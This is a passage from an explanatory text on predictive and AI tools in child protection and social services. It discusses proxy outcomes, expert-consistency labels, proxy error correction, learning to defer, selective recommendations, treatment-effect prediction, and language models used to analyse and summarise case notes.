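Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues (2018) proposed the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that shows when a model needs a new target. It involves imagining a model that predicts the proxy outcome perfectly and considering what would still be worrying. More data and better algorithms won't fix the problems that remain. For example, a model that predicted foster placement perfectly would give a low score to a child who is in danger now but could safely stay at home if the family got help.

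*Ground(less) Truth* therefore separates measurement, which means deciding what the model should predict, from prediction itself. Developers can check predictions against old records, but they can't check the measurement because no record shows the real harm. They can at least test whether a model trained on one proxy for harm also predicts others, such as later hospital visits. Of the 72 experiments the paper reviewed, 66 avoided the measurement problem by assuming that the proxy was the real aim. They also assumed that people and the model saw the same facts and that decisions did not affect outcomes.

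### Learning from cases where workers agree

Workers' past decisions contain some information about children who need help but not removal. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) propose training a model on those decisions in cases where experienced workers reliably agree, and on the recorded outcome in all other cases.

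Usually only one worker decides each report, so nobody can look up whether colleagues would have agreed. The researchers infer it instead:

1. They train a model to predict, from the records, whether workers screened a report in.
2. They keep the reports where this model puts the chance above 95% or below 5%.
3. They drop reports where the prediction depends on only a few workers. To find these, they calculate how much the prediction would move if each worker's past decisions counted slightly more. Someone who always works nights may have decided most reports of a certain kind, and her habits are not a consensus.
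4. For the remaining reports, they replace the recorded outcome with the workers' decision.
5. They train the final model on this mixture.

Suppose workers investigate 97% of reports about babies whose parents have a recent history of drug abuse, but courts remove few of these babies. A model trained on removals would give most of them low scores. The mixed labels would classify nearly all of them as high-risk.

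The method also helps with selective labels when workers always close a certain kind of report without investigating it. The usual statistical corrections fail for these reports because they need at least a few investigated cases, but this method uses the workers' agreement as the missing label.

The researchers tested the method on 46,544 reports that Allegheny County received from 2010 to 2014, before it had a tool. They compared the new model with one trained only on removals, using the quarter of screened-in reports that each model scored highest. The new model's top quarter included more families who later received services or whose allegations investigators substantiated, and it identified later removals about as well. The share of reports involving a Black child hardly changed. In the top quarter of all reports, it was 50.0% with the new model and 48.8% with the removal-only model.

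This evidence is weaker than it looks, because investigators from the same agency decide whether to substantiate an allegation and offer services. If they share the hotline workers' beliefs, a model that imitates hotline workers will predict the investigators' decisions well even if those beliefs are wrong.

The method also depends on expert agreement reflecting knowledge. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this in simulations with emergency room data. When every expert wrongly turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, the method still had an AUC of 80.7%, against 79.5% for a model trained only on the recorded outcome. The experts' errors were not consistent enough to pass the 95% test. When every expert turned away every woman, the method learned the prejudice and its AUC fell to 60.2%.

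It is also unclear how much the new score would help experienced workers, since it differs from the old one mainly in cases where they already agree with each other. Workers may lose trust in a tool that gives low scores to obviously worrying families, and the new score might prevent that. New staff and counties with less experienced workers could benefit more. The researchers used only past records and say they are not recommending that child protection agencies adopt the method.

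### Correcting a proxy's errors

If developers know how often a proxy is wrong, they can correct for it. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the proxy occurs when the real outcome does not, and $\beta$ the chance that it fails to occur when the real outcome does. If the model gives the proxy a probability of $q$, the probability of the real outcome is

$$p = \frac{q - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}$$

A proxy's error rates can depend on what the agency does. For example, an investigator who visits a family may find a reason for removal that would otherwise never have come up. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) use data from an American healthcare programme to show how large these differences in error rates can be. A model there used high medical costs as a proxy for high medical need.

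| Patients | High costs without high need ($\alpha$) | High need without high costs ($\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 38% |
| Enrolled in the programme | 64% | 13% |

Patients in the programme probably had higher costs because doctors watched them more closely. If the model gives an enrolled patient a 70% chance of high costs, the formula puts her chance of high need at about 26% when it uses the rates for enrolled patients. Using the rates for all patients instead gives an impossible 132%.

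Guerdan and colleagues estimate the error rates separately for people who did and did not receive the intervention. They then give more weight to people who were unlikely to end up in their group, so that each group resembles the whole population. Finally, they train the model with a penalty for mistakes that is adjusted to equal, on average, the penalty the model would have received on the real outcome. They tested this method on partly simulated data from randomized trials in healthcare and employment, so the tests did not involve professionals making decisions with the model.

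The method's assumptions would be hard to meet in child protection. The method requires records of everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, but hotline workers also hear the allegation. It also requires the error rates. The researchers can estimate these from cases where the true risk is known, for instance because experts are sure that it is almost zero. An agency could perhaps find a few such families, but it would be relying on its own judgment of who is safe, which the model was meant to improve.

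### Passing some cases to the worker

Another approach is to train a model to leave the cases it would handle poorly to a person. In older versions, the model abstains whenever its prediction is uncertain. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel (2018) pointed out in *Predict Responsibly* that this makes sense only if the person is likely to do better. Their method, *learning to defer*, takes into account both the model's uncertainty and the person's likely accuracy.

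The training procedure adds up the model's losses on the cases it keeps, the worker's losses on the cases it passes on, and a charge for the worker's time. It then looks for the model and the division of cases that make this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \Big[(1 - s_i)\,\ell(y_i, m_i) + s_i\big(\ell(y_i, w_i) + c\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome in case $i$, $m_i$ is the model's answer and $w_i$ is the worker's. The loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $c$ is the charge, and $s_i$ is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it doesn't. Take four invented reports, with a charge of 0.05:

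| Report | Model's chance of error | Worker's chance of error | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long history, vague allegation | 10% | 30% | Model |
| No history, detailed allegation | 40% | 15% | Worker |
| Family's records are in another county | 45% | 35% | Worker |
| Short history, ordinary allegation | 20% | 25% | Model |

The model alone would make 1.15 mistakes on average, the worker alone 1.05, and the two together 0.80. If the worker has time for only one report, she should take the one with the detailed allegation, which brings the total to 0.90. A model that handed over the case with its least certain prediction would give her the family from another county instead, and the total would be 1.05.

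Because the worker handles the cases the model passes on, the model can also specialise in the rest during training. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, 2020) made this easier by treating "pass it on" as one more answer the model can choose. With enough data, the method passes on a case when the expert is more likely than the model to be right.

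Madras and colleagues tested their method on criminal and health records with simulated decision-makers. Mozannar and Sontag used images and text, also mostly with simulated experts. Later work is more realistic. Jean Alves and colleagues (2024) allowed for several experts who each have limited time, but their fraud analysts were simulated too. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) used real radiologists' past readings of mammograms, and estimated that deferral could cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers. No professionals decided live cases in any of these tests.

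An agency that reserves every decision for its staff could still use deferral to decide when to show a score. But workers may behave differently once they know why the score is missing. Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues (2022) tested this with people identifying animals in wildlife photographs. Participants did better when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction.

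A more serious problem for child protection is that these methods score the worker's decisions against the proxy. If she investigates a family that needs help but not removal, the training procedure counts her decision as a mistake, and the model becomes less likely to defer to her. When De-Arteaga and colleagues ran Madras's method on the Allegheny records, it predicted removals about as well as their own model but was significantly worse at finding families who received services or had a substantiated allegation.

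They also suggest a version that withholds the score in cases where workers reliably agree. Workers need little help with these cases, and if the score matched a mistake they shared, they might take it as independent confirmation.

### Recommending only where it helps

Deferral compares the worker with the model, but when the worker makes every decision, the relevant comparison is between her decisions with and without advice. Even a recommendation more accurate than her own judgment is useless if she follows it only when she already agrees. It may do harm if it makes her reluctant to use what she knows, as McLaughlin and Spiess's theory predicts. They propose withholding recommendations in such cases.

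The rule is to recommend an action in cases of type $x$ only if

$$E[\text{loss with the recommendation} \mid x] < E[\text{loss without it} \mid x]$$

Suppose staff working alone correctly decide 65 of every 100 reports about families with long histories, and 75 when the tool makes a recommendation. For new families with detailed allegations, they correctly decide 85 alone and 78 with a recommendation. In 200 reports, half of each kind, staff will get 150 right if the tool never makes recommendations, 153 if it always does, and 160 if it does so only for families with long histories. This calculation uses the accuracy of the staff's decisions, not the tool's own accuracy.

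To apply the rule, an agency would first show recommendations in a random share of cases and compare decisions made with and without them for each type of case. It would then stop showing recommendations for the types of case where they made decisions worse, and preferably run a second trial, because some differences in the first will be due to chance. Selective labels make the comparison harder, but random assignment lets researchers estimate the change in errors with the method Ben-Michael and colleagues used in Dane County.

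*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) develops this approach and illustrates it with an online experiment on a simulated hiring task. The paper assumes that a recommendation never makes people more likely to do the opposite, which seems reasonable for most staff but might not hold for someone who resents the tool.

Some professionals already receive recommendations for only some cases. Kentucky's law included no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and Allegheny's defaults cover only some scores. Policy determined these cut-offs, so the examples show that selective advice is practical, but not that it is given in the right cases.

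### Predicting who will benefit

A score could also predict how much an intervention would lower a person's risk, which is the difference $p_0 - p_1$ in the earlier rule for deciding when to investigate. In the simplest method, developers train one model on people who received the intervention and another on people who didn't, then subtract the first model's prediction from the second's. This works best with data from a randomized trial of the intervention. With ordinary records, developers need people of every type both with and without the intervention, and must assume that the records include everything that influenced who received it.

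Even with a trial, benefit is much harder to estimate than risk. Earlier, we imagined that an investigation would lower one child's risk from 48% to 46% and another's from 14% to 8%. A trial would need about 13,600 children (3,400 of each kind with an investigation and 3,400 of each kind without) to have an 80% chance of detecting that the second kind benefits more, at the usual 5% significance level. The Colorado trial had 4,681. It also randomized the score, not the investigation, and the score barely changed how many children teams investigated, so the trial provides little evidence about which children investigations help.

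An agency could not ethically choose at random which serious allegations to investigate. It could more easily assign places at random in a service with a waiting list, such as parenting classes or home visits, because some families will miss out anyway.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Susan Athey, Niall Keleher and Jann Spiess, 2023) shows why the effort may be worthwhile. The researchers analysed an experiment in which more than 53,000 American college students could receive reminders to renew their financial aid. Reminders worked best for students with a middling chance of renewing, so targeting those least likely to renew, as many programmes would, was a poor strategy. Those students may have had problems that a message could not solve. The researchers estimated that reminding a well-chosen half of the students would achieve about three quarters of the benefit of reminding everyone.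 However, no professional had to accept the model's advice, and a reminder is far simpler than a social worker's visit.

The Swiss employment trial gave caseworkers such predictions for live cases, but Liu and colleagues note that the caseworkers largely ignored them. Predicting the right thing is therefore not enough to get staff to use a tool.

### Language models for case notes

Most of what a worker knows about a family is in written notes, which the usual scoring models cannot process. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers and staff at a large Canadian child welfare agency tried to use these notes without predicting risk. The agency worried that it was staying involved with some families longer than necessary.

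Within a family's first month of ongoing services, a caseworker there writes a plan with goals, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers first compared the plans with later case notes, using a program that groups texts by topic. They then used a language model, Llama 3.1, to pick out the notes about the goals, and checked its output against their own labels. They could run this model locally to protect the families' privacy. Finally, they used it to sort the notes by theme.

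Moon and colleagues conclude that such tools could alert workers to progress or to a case that is departing from its plan. But the tools failed to detect developments that take social work training to judge, and practitioners most wanted help with these. A newer model than Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, might do better, but it still could not recover a judgment that the caseworker never wrote down. The study analysed existing notes and did not test whether the tool changed what caseworkers did or how soon they closed cases.

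Summaries are a more obvious use, since few workers have time to read a thick file. Moon and colleagues cite research by Nelson and others in which caseworkers for homeless people saw value in them. As with explanations of scores, workers' favorable opinions don't show that summaries improve decisions.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Sam Rickman, 2025) tested whether a person's gender affects what language models include in summaries of care notes. Rickman had the models summarise the notes of 617 people receiving adult social care from a London council, then summarise them again with only the person's gender changed. Google's Gemma emphasised health problems more when the person was a man, while Llama 3 showed no such pattern. If a council gives more care to people whose needs sound greater, women could get less help because of the model it uses. But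 Rickman compared only the summaries, so we don't know how much the difference would affect social workers' decisions.

An omission in a summary is harder to catch than a wrong score. When Allegheny's software displayed scores that were too low, workers could still see the family's history, and many investigated anyway. If a summary leaves out the history, the worker has no reason to suspect that anything is missing, and she may never open the file because the summary was meant to save her from reading it. In the earlier example, a caller's detail raised a child's risk from 14% to 33%. If the summary omits that detail, the worker will see an ordinary case and close the report.

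An agency can also check scores in bulk by recalculating them from the correct records, as researchers did in Allegheny. To find omissions in a summary, someone has to read the original notes and decide which facts mattered. Linking each sentence of the summary to its source would help workers catch invented or distorted statements, but not omissions. To measure how much flawed summaries harm decisions, an agency could give some staff the full notes of old cases and others only the summaries, then compare what they decide.
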